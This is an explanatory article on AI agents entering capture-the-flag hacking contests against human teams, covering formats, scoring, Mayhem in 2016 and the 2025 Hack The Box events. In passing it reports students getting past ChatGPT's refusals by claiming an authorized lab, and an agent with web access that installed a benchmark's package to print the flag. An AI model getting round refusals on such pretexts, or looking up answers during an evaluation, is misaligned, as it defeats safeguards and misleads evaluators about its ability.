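# AI agents in live capture-the-flag competitions against human teams

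## How capture-the-flag contests work and how AI agents enter them

In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, teams solve computer-security problems for points. DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in the United States, has held one since 1996, and students, professionals and hobbyists now play hundreds more each year. In 2025 research groups and AI companies began openly entering AI agents against the human teams, and within a year ordinary competitors were running their own agents. How much an agent's placing means depends on the format, the scoring and the amount of human help, which vary between contests.

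### Challenges and flags

Organizers hide a flag in each problem, which players call a challenge. The flag is a short string of text that a player can reach only by breaking the system. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, explains that flags usually follow a published pattern, such as the contest's name followed by some text in curly brackets. Players can therefore recognize a flag when they see one, and a computer can check it without a judge.

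In an invented challenge called Lost Receipt, the contest page gives a one-line description ("Our shop never loses a receipt") and the address of a small web shop. A player places a pretend order, and the shop shows her receipt on a page whose address ends in 52. She changes the 52 to 51 and gets a stranger's receipt, so the server evidently sends any receipt to anyone who types its number. She writes a few lines of code to fetch receipts 1 to 50 and search each page for "demo{", which begins every flag in this contest. Receipt 17 contains demo{n0t_y0ur_r3ceipt}. She pastes that string into the contest's website, which checks it against the stored answer and gives her team 100 points.

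Lost Receipt belongs to the web category, where players exploit flaws in websites and the programs behind them. In pwn (from "owning" a machine), they take control of a running program, often by sending input that overruns its memory. In reversing, they work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Crypto challenges ask players to break a weak or misused encryption scheme. In forensics, they recover hidden data from files, memory dumps or recordings of network traffic. Misc covers everything else, from mazes to programming puzzles.

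Some challenges consist entirely of downloadable files, and a team can solve them on its own computers. Others run on a remote server, and many combine the two. In combined challenges, the download is often a copy of the code running on the server, according to *What is a CTF?*, a guide by Hack The Box, which runs contests and training labs.

### Jeopardy and attack/defence

Most public contests use the jeopardy format, a set of separate challenges, each worth points. Teams can work on them in roughly any order and cannot interfere with one another. Online events typically last 24 or 48 hours, usually over a weekend, according to rCTF's guide for organizers, *Running a successful CTF*.

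In the attack/defence format, each team runs its own copy of several vulnerable services while attacking the other teams' copies. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account, describes how this works. At regular intervals, called ticks, the organizers' system places new flags in every team's services. Teams score by stealing opponents' flags, protecting their own, and keeping their services working, so they can't just switch off a program they have failed to repair. Teams also record incoming traffic and can copy an attack used against them to use on another team. DEF CON picks its finalists with a jeopardy round and then plays mainly attack/defence. CTFtime, which lists CTFs and ranks teams worldwide, likens the DEF CON contest to a World Cup.

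Attack/defence contests are harder to organise and harder for beginners, so public events rarely use them. The jeopardy format is also easier for an AI agent to enter, because each challenge stays the same while the agent works on it.

### Scoring and ties

In the simplest scoring scheme, the organizers fix each challenge's value in advance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a university contest of 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1000 points according to difficulty. But challenge authors can misjudge difficulty, and many contests instead use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge starts at a high value and loses points as more teams solve it.

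Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, found that at least 45 of the 192 online contests held between January and August 2025 ran on CTFd, an open-source contest platform. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, a page of the platform's documentation, sets out a formula that amounts to this:

value = initial − (initial − minimum) × (solves ÷ decay)²

Here "decay" is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum value. A challenge that starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20, is worth 475 points after 5 solves, 400 after 10, 275 after 15, and 100 from the twentieth solve on. The drop applies to every team that has solved the challenge, including the first, so a team's score can fall when other teams solve it later. Other contests reduce the value by a fixed amount per solve. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula*, for a 2026 event, subtracts 10 points for each further solve,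 from 500 to a minimum of 100.

If most teams run agents that solve the same easy challenges, the point values of those challenges fall towards the minimum, and the few challenges the agents can't solve decide the contest. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by the security consultancy Include Security, reports that this still happens at the hardest events.

Contests usually break ties by time. On CTFd, the team that reached the shared score first ranks higher, and the rCTF guide recommends the same rule. The rule matters little when scores are widely spread, but when many teams achieve a full solve, meaning they solve every challenge, only speed determines their order.

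### What an agent needs

An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop without a person choosing each step. In the plan, act, observe loop that Tang and colleagues describe, the model reasons about what to try, issues a command and reads the output, then repeats these steps until it has a valid flag or exhausts its budget. On Lost Receipt, an agent would fetch the shop's front page, place an order, notice the number in the address and write much the same few lines of code as the human player.

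The model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For a CTF, the harness has to include a computer where the agent can run commands, normally a Linux system with security tools installed. The agent must also be able to read the challenge descriptions, download the files, connect to the remote machines, submit flags and learn whether they were right.

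Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, entered several agents in a large Hack The Box contest in March 2025. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside machine, which Palisade's harness wasn't designed for. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) attributes the agents' poor showing to this. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools and harness. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, a set of old challenges on which the reported success rate rose from 40 to 92 percent after five weeks of such work. A low placing may therefore reflect the harness more than the model.

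Competitors often write their own scripts to collect challenges from the contest website. Some organizers provide a connection between AI models and the contest platform. Hack The Box offers one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside software. Its *MCP Server options for admins* lists three settings: an organizer can turn the connection off, make it optional, or admit only participants who use it. Competitors can still paste challenges into a chatbot when the connection is off.

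### Who is doing the solving

In an autonomous entry, no person helps solve challenges after the contest starts. Include Security reports that at the 2026 BSidesSF contest in San Francisco, the leading teams had software that monitored the contest site for new challenges, assigned several agents to each one and submitted any flag that appeared in the agents' output. This definition doesn't cover preparation, which can take a long time. The makers of CAI, an agent from the company Alias Robotics, spent about 500 hours developing the harness they used in March 2025.

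An AI-assisted team is a human team that uses models or agents and may steer them. The label covers quite different activities. Some players keep a chatbot open, paste in pieces of a challenge and try out the suggestions by hand. At BSidesSF in 2025, the Include Security writer saw ChatGPT on the screens of almost half the players. A year later, the same writer ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a separate window for each challenge, and solved almost all of them with a one-line prompt and occasional redirection.

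Assisted entries can also be hard to distinguish from autonomous ones. *Attack of the Agents* (b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0, 2025) describes an internal Hack The Box event in which most players used models as co-pilots and made the decisions themselves, while one agent solved 4 of the 10 challenges, all easy or very easy, after "minimal initial input from a user". That agent's entry could count as assisted or autonomous, depending on what the user typed.

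A correct flag shows that a team has the answer, but not whether a person or an AI agent found it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organizers sorted submissions into human-in-the-loop, autonomous and hybrid work, and required full conversation logs or the agent's own record of its actions. A challenge earned no points if the record reached the correct flag without showing the steps that led to it. In contests that don't require such records, the only evidence that an agent worked autonomously is the entrant's word.

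### Old challenges and new ones

Researchers had already been testing models on CTF challenges for years, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of challenges from past competitions. These benchmarks are vulnerable to contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a challenge or its solution before the test, in training or by searching. Players publish their solutions after a contest, and those write-ups now serve as training material. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one collection of 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. Lee and colleagues, who use "contamination" only for memorised material and call lookups cheating, gave an agent web access and found in its logs that it had installed a benchmark's own software package and printed the flag. Contamination remains a wider problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found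 that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. It is less certain how much contamination inflates CTF scores. *AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without them. Live contests avoid much of this doubt because their challenges are new, which is one reason Anthropic gives for entering its Claude models in them.

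### How to read a rank

A hypothetical 48-hour jeopardy contest with fixed scoring has ten challenges: six worth 100 points, three worth 200 and one worth 500. Three hundred teams register, and 80 solve at least one challenge. The lines below are from its scoreboard.

| Final rank | Team | Kind of entry | Points after 1 hour | Final points | Time of last solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kestrels | Human team | 300 | 1700 | 31 h 10 min |
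| 2 | Night Shift | AI-assisted team | 600 | 1700 | 40 h 05 min |
| 12 | Tin Owl | Autonomous, started on time | 1000 | 1200 | 2 h 20 min |
| 13 | Lantern | Human team | 400 | 1200 | 9 h 45 min |
| 14 | Brass Crab | Autonomous, started 10 hours late | 0 | 1200 | 11 h 15 min |
| 80 | Mudlarks | Human team | 0 | 100 | 47 h 30 min |

Tin Owl finished 12th, which put it in the top 4 percent of the 300 registered teams and the top 15 percent of the 80 active teams, those that solved at least one challenge. The 4 percent figure overstates the agent's performance because it counts teams that signed up but never played, while the 15 percent figure slightly understates it by leaving out teams that tried but solved nothing.

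An agent's peak rank is the best position it holds at any moment in a contest, and its final rank is its position when the contest closes. Tin Owl led the whole field after one hour, so its makers could truthfully advertise a peak rank of first. It had solved eight challenges by then but solved only one more in the remaining 47 hours. Its final rank of twelfth reflects its failure to solve the 500-point challenge, which all eleven teams above it solved.

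Tin Owl, Lantern and Brass Crab solved the same nine challenges, so their ranking depends only on when they finished. Brass Crab took 75 minutes, compared with 140 for Tin Owl, but ranks two places lower because someone started it late.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the agent CAI ranked 6th overall during the first three hours of the AI vs. Humans contest in March 2025. Its makers then paused it, and it finished 20th. Petrov and Volkov count 403 registered teams and 158 active ones, which puts 20th place in the top 5 percent of registered teams or the top 13 percent of active ones. CAI and three other agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, but the other three finished 21st, 30th and 33rd because they were slower.

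## Machine entrants before 2025

The clearest case before 2025 of a machine playing live against strong human teams was in 2016, when a system called Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest and came last. In 2023 and 2024, researchers published ranks for language models. They got most of these ranks by running a model on the challenges from a finished contest and working out where its score would have placed it.

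### Mayhem at DEF CON in 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge as a CTF for computers only. More than 100 American groups registered, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds over about nine hours. DARPA cut the machines off from outside help and sent them compiled programs without source code. Each machine had to find flaws in the programs, prove them with working attacks, and repair its own copies without breaking them or slowing them down.

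Mayhem won the $2 million first prize for ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company. Its chief executive, Brumley (2018), explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that Mayhem combined two main ways of finding bugs, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down a particular path. Fuzzing found 67 percent of the bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent, though symbolic execution often reached the promising stretch of code where the fuzzer then found the bug. For defence, Mayhem rewrote the compiled programs, adding general protections and then specific checks wherever it had found a flaw. It tested each patch and might keep the flawed original if the patch slowed the program by more than 5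 percent, unless an attack seemed likely.

In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) found from the score files that Mayhem had done nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. It still won, partly because the scoring rewarded inaction. A system could earn up to 400 points per program each round, and a system that never patched or attacked anything would have earned 200 for each program no rival had broken and 100 for each program a rival had broken. fuzyll calculated that such a system would have scored 258,500 points, which could have put it third behind Mayhem (270,042) and the runner-up (262,036). The estimate may be a little high, since some attacks that failed on patched programs might have worked on unpatched ones.

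Mayhem went straight from this final into the DEF CON CTF. According to DARPA (2016), it was the first machine invited to that contest. The organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), had rebuilt their game to make this possible, as they describe in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) and earlier posts on the same site. Every challenge was a program for DARPA's stripped-down test system. Teams uploaded their attacks and patches to a scoring server, which shared each patch with all the other teams. An attack had to take control of part of the processor's state or leak protected memory, rather than capture a flag. The format therefore suited Mayhem far better than an ordinary DEF CON final would have.

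Mayhem finished 15th of 15 with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon University's team PPP, had 113,555. LegitBS corrected these scores by rerunning the game afterwards to fix an error in how it had repeated teams' attacks. Mayhem was often ahead of some human teams during play, and Brumley said this happened on two of the three days. Alex Rebert, who led the Mayhem team, remembered it being second or third from last for much of the contest, which would put its peak rank at about 13th.

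In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast, Rebert and several PPP players told Vamosi what went wrong. PPP's captain recalled that the contest had a dozen or fewer programs, all very hard, whereas DARPA's final had around 100, mostly easy or middling. DARPA was afraid of leaks, so LegitBS had to write its own version of the agency's infrastructure and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The traffic records that teams received, which are a good source of other people's attacks, had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed and read them the other way round, but Mayhem could not interpret them until Rebert spent a night of the contest fixing its software, after which it found a few more crashes.

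LegitBS called Mayhem the first autonomous computer system to play in the DEF CON CTF, but it was only loosely autonomous because people repaired it overnight during the competition. The organizers had relaxed the rules to let people work on Mayhem's team. Rebert said these people were mostly there to keep Mayhem running. Their overnight fix solved no challenge directly, but it helped Mayhem find bugs it had been missing, and a strict rule against human help after the start would have forbidden it.

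Mayhem also beat the best players to at least one attack. One program had a bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and Mayhem used it against PPP while PPP's George Hotz was still working out how to exploit it. PPP also copied some of Mayhem's patches, knowing that the machine didn't plant backdoors in them. Brumley, who was both PPP's faculty mentor and the head of ForAllSecure, credits the machine with precision and brute force, and people with a sense of where to look and the ability to invent new kinds of attack. Mayhem searched only for the kinds of flaw its makers had programmed it to find.

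Shellphish, another finalist from DARPA's contest, used its machine to help its human players and came 10th. Rebert pointed out that a good result from such a team could be due to the people or the system. The same uncertainty affects most of the language-model results from 2023.

### PentestGPT and a contest from 2021

PentestGPT was an early attempt to have a language model direct a person in breaking into a computer system. It keeps a tree of what has been tried and what remains, picks the next task, and turns it into exact commands. A person types those commands and enters the results. The best version used GPT-4.

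*PentestGPT* (2023) reports that the system solved 9 of the 21 challenges in picoMini, a jeopardy contest from Carnegie Mellon and the team redpwn, scoring 1,400 points and placing 24th among the 248 teams with valid submissions. The contest took place in 2021. A human player, ret2basic, records a 28th place out of 248 on that year's scoreboard in *picoMini by redpwn*. PentestGPT tried the challenges after the contest, when they were open to anyone for practice and players had had two years to publish solutions.

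The rank also depends on a generous scoring rule, which counted a challenge as solved if PentestGPT succeeded in any of five tries. It solved two of the nine only once. Weighting each challenge's points by its success rate gives an expected score of about 720 for a single try at each, roughly half the published total. The paper points out that human teams can retry challenges too, but in a live contest their retries use up limited time.

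It is unclear how much the person at the keyboard contributed to PentestGPT's picoMini result. In the paper's worked example, the tester supplies no expert knowledge. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) examined a different demonstration, in which PentestGPT's developer broke into a Hack The Box practice machine and worked out without the model's help that a firewall was causing a tool to fail. That doesn't prove that anyone gave similar help on picoMini, but it means the result there, already a replay, was at best an assisted one.

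### A contest for language-model users

CSAW, New York University's annual security event, added a competition for people using language models in 2023. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first one. Students in teams of up to three had to get their solutions from a model and submit the transcript. Eight teams did so, all with ChatGPT. The best team solved 12 of 26 challenges, the worst solved 2, and the average was about 6. The teams spent some effort getting around refusals, for instance by telling ChatGPT that they were students working in an authorized lab. One team told the model, "I am simply a vessel to provide you information", in an attempt to hand over all the decisions.

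The competition had no unassisted human teams to compare these results with. Its challenges came from the qualifying round of CSAW's ordinary CTF, which had already taken place. Xi and colleagues give the figures for this and the next two years:

| Year and track | Teams | Participants | Teams with valid submissions | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 33 | 8 | People steering a model |
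| 2024 | 42 | 96 | 5 | Agents |
| 2025, in class | 18 | 29 | 18 | Agents |
| 2025, standard | 75 | 265 | 22 | 17 steered, 2 agents, 3 hybrid |
| 2025, expert | 2 | 5 | 2 | Agents |

The organizers classified entries by who made the decisions. In a human-in-the-loop entry, people ran the tools and rewrote the prompts as they went. In an autonomous entry, they could start, stop and watch the agent, but not edit a prompt or type a command while it was solving. Hybrid teams let an agent work, stepped in when it got stuck, and had to document each handover.

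When the competition moved to agents in 2024, 42 teams produced only five valid submissions. In the 2025 standard track, which had 16 challenges, steered entries solved 2.7 on average, agents 5.5 and hybrids 7.7. The agent and hybrid averages come from five teams combined, and Xi and colleagues warn that the teams may have differed in experience and engineering effort. Teams were also scored on creativity, which made up 30 percent of the score in the first two years and 50 percent in 2025.

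Shao and colleagues also ran models without human help on the same 26 challenges from the 2023 qualifier. GPT-4, which could run commands and decompile programs, had ten attempts at each challenge and solved 12 of the 26, as many as the best student team. It scored 1,319 points, which would have ranked it 135th of 1,176 teams in the qualifier when counting only those 26 challenges. The median team had 225 points. The rank is simulated, because GPT-4 did not play while the qualifier was open. The comparison also left out 11 of the qualifier's 37 challenges, including nine on incident response that depended heavily on human involvement.

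### Agents and machine-only contests in 2024

CTFAgent was the nearest thing to an autonomous agent on a public scoreboard in 2024. Ji, Wu and colleagues built it around GPT-4 and described it in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025). It could look up techniques in notes taken from about a thousand old write-ups, use a professional decompiler, and exchange messages with a remote server line by line, a task earlier harnesses had handled badly.

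Ji and colleagues tested CTFAgent on picoCTF 2024, a large contest that Carnegie Mellon runs mainly for students. It solved 19 of the 46 challenges and scored 1,875 points, placing around 1,640th of 6,957 participants, in the top 23.6 percent. An earlier framework from New York University solved 12 and placed in the top 47.2 percent. CTFAgent solved 7 of the 8 miscellaneous challenges but only 1 of the 9 in pwn (binary exploitation).

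It is unclear whether CTFAgent submitted its flags while picoCTF was open. Ji and colleagues write that it "ranked" among the participants, which suggests a live entry, but they present the run as an evaluation on the contest's challenges. They could equally have determined the rank by comparing its score with the final scoreboard, as Shao and colleagues had done with GPT-4.

DARPA's second contest for machines, the AI Cyber Challenge, began in 2023 and held a competitive round in 2024. Teams built systems to find and patch software flaws under strict time limits, and automated checks tested the patches. No human team had the same tasks and deadline, so the rankings don't show how the systems would have done against people. In 2016, for example, Mayhem came first of seven systems in the final of DARPA's first contest, then last of fifteen against human teams at DEF CON days later.

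### Which event was first

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research describe their March 2025 contest with Hack The Box as the first public, real-time match between "fully autonomous AI agents" and experienced human teams. The only similar event they knew of was the AI Cyber Challenge, which they said differed because it focused on defence. Mayhem is a much closer precedent, because it played publicly and in real time against 14 of the world's strongest teams more than eight years earlier.

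Palisade's statement can still be true despite Mayhem if "fully autonomous" is held to a strict standard, which Mayhem would fail because of Rebert's overnight repair. It can also be true if "AI agents" means only language-model agents, which is how most people would have read the phrase in 2025. Mayhem had no language model and relied on program-analysis methods that its makers had built by hand.

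Palisade's event is best described as the first known contest in which language-model agents openly competed on their own against experienced human teams. PentestGPT needed a person and replayed an old contest, the CSAW competition had no unassisted teams, and GPT-4's 135th place was simulated. CTFAgent is the one possible exception, but if its picoCTF run was live, it competed largely against students. No other autonomous language-model entry from 2023 or 2024 has been found in a live contest against human teams, though someone may have run one under an ordinary team name.

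## The two Hack The Box contests of March 2025

Palisade Research and Hack The Box held AI vs Humans in mid-March 2025, and a week later Palisade opened an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest. CAI, the agent from Alias Robotics, was the best AI entrant in both, finishing 20th in the first and 859th in the second. The drop was only partly due to harder challenges. CAI's makers also switched it off after three hours, though the contest lasted more than five days, and most of the agents were built to work on local files, while many of the challenges ran on remote machines.

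### Who entered AI vs Humans

CTFtime listed AI vs Humans as a 48-hour jeopardy contest starting at 15:00 UTC on 14 March, with $7,500 in prizes. The challenges covered only crypto and reversing, and ranged from Very Easy to Medium. CTFtime gave the contest a rating weight of zero, so winning it did not improve a team's world ranking. That may have kept some of the strongest teams away. Still, the top human players had years of professional CTF experience, and one had played on several internationally ranked teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

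Players could solve all 20 challenges offline on their own computers, so the agents avoided the connection problem they had a week later. Petrov and Volkov, who ran the event for Palisade, set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the challenges. They opened the AI track to anyone and offered prize money to attract entrants.

Those entrants put very different amounts of work into their harnesses. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours on theirs. A participant called Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly on prompts for two existing agents, Claude Code and a research agent built for CTFs called EnIGMA. Palisade entered an off-the-shelf Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes another entry, for which the company gave Claude tools to read the challenge files and submit flags.

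CAI was only roughly autonomous, although Hack The Box and Palisade presented the entrants as autonomous agents. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision". A person watching the system can press Ctrl+C at any point and give it advice, and its makers regard fully autonomous security agents as premature. They don't report what advice, if any, they gave during the contest. If someone helped with even one challenge, CAI's 20th place strictly belongs to an AI-assisted team. Claude's entry was closer to full autonomy, since the researcher responsible went back to moving house after starting it 32 minutes late.

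### What 20th place meant

The table shows the four agents on Petrov and Volkov's list that solved 19 challenges, and where they placed among the 403 registered and 158 active teams.

| Agent | Final rank | Solved | Among registered teams | Among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20th | 19 of 20 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| Second-placed agent | 21st | 19 of 20 | top 5.2% | top 13.3% |
| FCT | 30th | 19 of 20 | top 7.4% | top 19.0% |
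| Fourth-placed agent | 33rd | 19 of 20 | top 8.2% | top 20.9% |

Palisade's summary quotes only the figure for registered teams, which gives CAI credit for beating 245 teams that solved nothing.

According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI ranked directly below them because it was the fastest of the teams that solved 19 challenges. It could have ranked higher only by solving the remaining challenge.

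CAI was 6th when its makers stopped it at the three-hour mark, so at least 14 teams overtook it afterwards. Those teams must have solved a twentieth challenge, because a team that reached 19 later than CAI ranked below it. Until then, the best agents and the best people had worked at about the same speed. In a graph that The Decoder reproduces, the median of the top three agents runs close to the median of the top ten human teams for most of the first two hours. CAI was the first entrant, human or AI, to solve the ThreeKeys challenge, four minutes ahead of a human team, M53. It captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next agent did.

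Some of the published comparisons make the human teams look weaker than they were. *Cybersecurity AI*, a paper by CAI's makers, compares a 95 percent solve rate for the AI teams with 71 percent for "top human teams", but the top human teams in this contest solved everything. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also correctly point out that the AI teams had higher and more consistent scores than the human ones. But the AI side consisted of a handful of groups that had prepared an agent for the contest, while the human side included anyone who had signed up and solved something. Small human teams could also do well, as Heroes Cyber Security did by coming second with two members.

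### How many teams took part

Published accounts of the contest disagree about its size.

| Account | AI entrants | AI entrants with 19 solves | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | | 4 | 403 registered, 158 active |
| The Decoder, on Palisade's results | 6 teams, 7 agents | 4 | about 150 human teams |
| Hack The Box | 8 | 5 | 403 in all, about 150 active human teams |
| Anthropic | 8 | | 161 |
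| *Cybersecurity AI* | | | 163 |

The Decoder's two figures are consistent if one of the six teams ran two agents. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because Palisade had more than one agent of its own to try.

The counts of seven and eight AI teams probably differ because Petrov and Volkov's list is missing one entry. Anthropic reports that Claude finished 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams. The list has FCT in 30th place, but with only two agents above it. If one more agent solved 19 challenges and finished between 22nd and 29th, FCT becomes the fourth AI team, the number of agents with 19 solves rises from four to the five that Hack The Box counted, and the total rises from seven to eight. FCT would then be Anthropic's entry. None of the accounts states this, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's calculation that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI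 teams if it had started on time. To come first among them, Claude would have had to beat CAI, which would have put it 20th or better on Petrov and Volkov's scoreboard. Anthropic's ranking must therefore include at least two extra human teams near the top, even though Petrov and Volkov supplied the data for it.

The totals of 158, 161 and 163 are harder to explain. Hack The Box's 150 active human teams plus eight AI teams would make exactly 158, but 150 looks rounded, so the match may be a coincidence. The larger totals could include test accounts or teams that Palisade removed. Hack The Box also reports 403 human teams but ranks CAI 20th among the same 403, so that figure must include the AI teams. The choice of total hardly matters for judging the agents, since CAI came 20th of 158 by Palisade's count and 21st of 163 by its makers' later count, which are both about the top 13 percent.

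### The challenge no agent solved

Every AI team failed on the same challenge. Hack The Box suggested two possible reasons but said it could confirm neither. One was that the solution required inspecting a program's memory while it was running. In its article, Hack The Box argues that AI coding agents are good at reading code but "do not actually run the code to inspect live state".

The harnesses whose workings are known let AI models run programs. CAI runs commands on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools installed, and even its simplest configuration has one tool, a Linux command line. Claude Code can run programs too. During another contest that month, Anthropic found that Claude progressed much faster with access to Kali Linux than when a researcher pasted challenges into a chat window.

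EnIGMA, which Imperturbable adapted, came with the ability to execute code, which Hack The Box thought was missing. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists the original version's tools, including a decompiler, a tool for exchanging messages with a remote server, and a debugger, which can pause a running program and show what is in its memory. Models don't necessarily use such tools regularly, according to the same paper, so the debugger may have gone unused on this challenge. That would still be a different weakness from being unable to execute code.

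An older Palisade harness is the closest match for the guess. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) let their agent run shell commands and Python but banned interactive tools to keep the harness simple and reliable. The agent could start a program and read its output, but couldn't step through it in a debugger as a human player would.

Hack The Box's other guess was heavy obfuscation, meaning that the code was so scrambled that a solver would have to extract and reorder pieces of it before it made sense. This is plausible for a reversing challenge, but nobody has published a test of it. Later in the article, Hack The Box undermines both guesses by saying that the only obstacle was the format of the data and recommending that future agents learn to read images. It also praises the agents' web exploitation, although the contest had no web category. For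 both reasons, it's hard to give its diagnosis much weight.

According to Anthropic, the challenge that the agents failed also had the lowest solve rate among the human teams, about 14 percent. With roughly 150 active human teams, that is 21 or 22 successes, including the 19 teams that solved everything. If each of eight agents had had an independent 14 percent chance of solving it, all eight would still have failed about 30 percent of the time (0.86⁸ ≈ 0.30). By that standard, the result shows no special weakness in AI.

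The standard is too lenient, though, because these agents had solved the other 19 challenges, and human teams that got that far must have had a much better chance than 14 percent of solving the last one. However, several of the agents ran on Claude models and would tend to fail on the same challenges, so their eight failures are weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be. CAI also stopped trying after three hours, when at least 14 of the 19 teams that eventually solved the challenge had not yet done so.

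### Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse was a contest for people to which Palisade had added an AI track. It ran for 128 hours, from 13:00 UTC on 21 March to 21:00 UTC on 26 March, according to Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*. Its 62 challenges went well beyond crypto and reversing to include web, pwn, forensics, hardware and coding, among other categories. The winning team received prizes worth more than $30,000, mostly training subscriptions, with $2,674 in cash. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that 18,369 people took part in 8,129 teams.

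Four agents entered. CAI did best, solving 20 challenges (32 percent) and finishing 859th, in the top 10.6 percent of registered teams. The Decoder puts it in the top 21 percent of active teams, which implies about 4,100 active teams. CAI's makers report its score as 30 of 77 flags (39 percent). Both counts are correct, because some challenges contained more than one flag, and a caption in *Cybersecurity AI* gives both.

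CAI did all this in three hours. It was 22nd when its makers stopped it, and at least 837 teams passed it in the remaining 125 hours. (*Cybersecurity AI* describes the contest as offering 72 hours, which understates how much time CAI left unused.) The final rank is therefore a poor estimate of what CAI could have done. The early rank is also a poor estimate, because agents often solve quickly the challenges they can solve at all, and nobody knows how many more CAI would have solved on the second day.

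CAI's developers present the two contests as evidence that it improved. It captured 19 flags in three hours at the first and, after changes to its design, 30 in three hours at the second. But the 30 flags came from 20 challenges, only one more than at the first contest. The challenges were also different, so even a large increase would have been hard to interpret.

Palisade's own agents finished far lower because their harness couldn't connect to outside machines, so it could handle only about 21 challenges, roughly a third of the total. A perfect agent with that harness would have solved about as many challenges as CAI did, so Palisade's low placing was mostly due to the missing connection. AI vs Humans could not have exposed this defect, because Palisade had chosen challenges that didn't need a connection.

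### The one-hour time horizon

Petrov and Volkov also used the human results to estimate how difficult a challenge had to be before agents began to fail. They used a method from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and measured difficulty by the time a challenge takes people. They concluded that agents could reliably solve challenges that took a median human participant up to about an hour of effort. They had to base this estimate on Cyber Apocalypse because the leading agents had failed on only one of the 20 challenges in AI vs Humans, which was too few to show the difficulty at which failures begin.

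The calculation uses one human time for each challenge, which in the graph that The Decoder reproduces is the median time among the top 1 percent of human teams. If five such teams had taken 20, 30, 50, 90 and 200 minutes over a challenge, its human time would be 50 minutes. Each challenge is a dot, green if AI solved it and red if not, plotted by human time on a logarithmic scale. Green dots cluster towards the short times and red dots towards the long ones, with some overlap.

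METR's method fits a logistic curve through such dots, which can be written as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the human time for a challenge and p is the estimated probability that AI solves it. Fitting the model means finding the values of h and b that make the observed pattern of green and red most likely. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls off as challenges get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half. For Cyber Apocalypse the fitted horizon was about 1.3 hours.

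The chance of success at other challenge lengths depends on the slope, b. If b were 1, the curve would give agents a 73 percent chance of solving a 39-minute challenge and a 27 percent chance of solving a 156-minute one. For an 80 percent chance, the challenge would have to take people no more than about 30 minutes. "Reliably" overstates a threshold at which half the attempts fail. The probability also describes the spread across different challenges, so an agent given the same 78-minute challenge ten times might solve it every time or never.

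The horizon is meaningful only if we know whose solving times it is based on. The formula uses only the ratio of h to t, so if a slower group takes three times as long on every challenge, the best-fitting h also triples, and the same agents with the same solves have a horizon of 3.9 hours. Petrov and Volkov's summary refers to a median participant, but the 78 minutes are based on the top 1 percent. Typical participants are presumably slower, so the horizon measured by their times ought to be longer than 78 minutes, and "an hour or less" would be an underestimate.

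A team has a solving time only if it solves the challenge. Most ordinary teams don't solve the hard challenges, so the recorded times come from the strongest or luckiest teams. The median time among successful teams can therefore make a hard challenge look quicker than it would be for the whole field. Restricting the sample to the best teams reduces this problem, but the result then describes only a small elite. One percent of the field is about 80 registered teams or 40 active ones.

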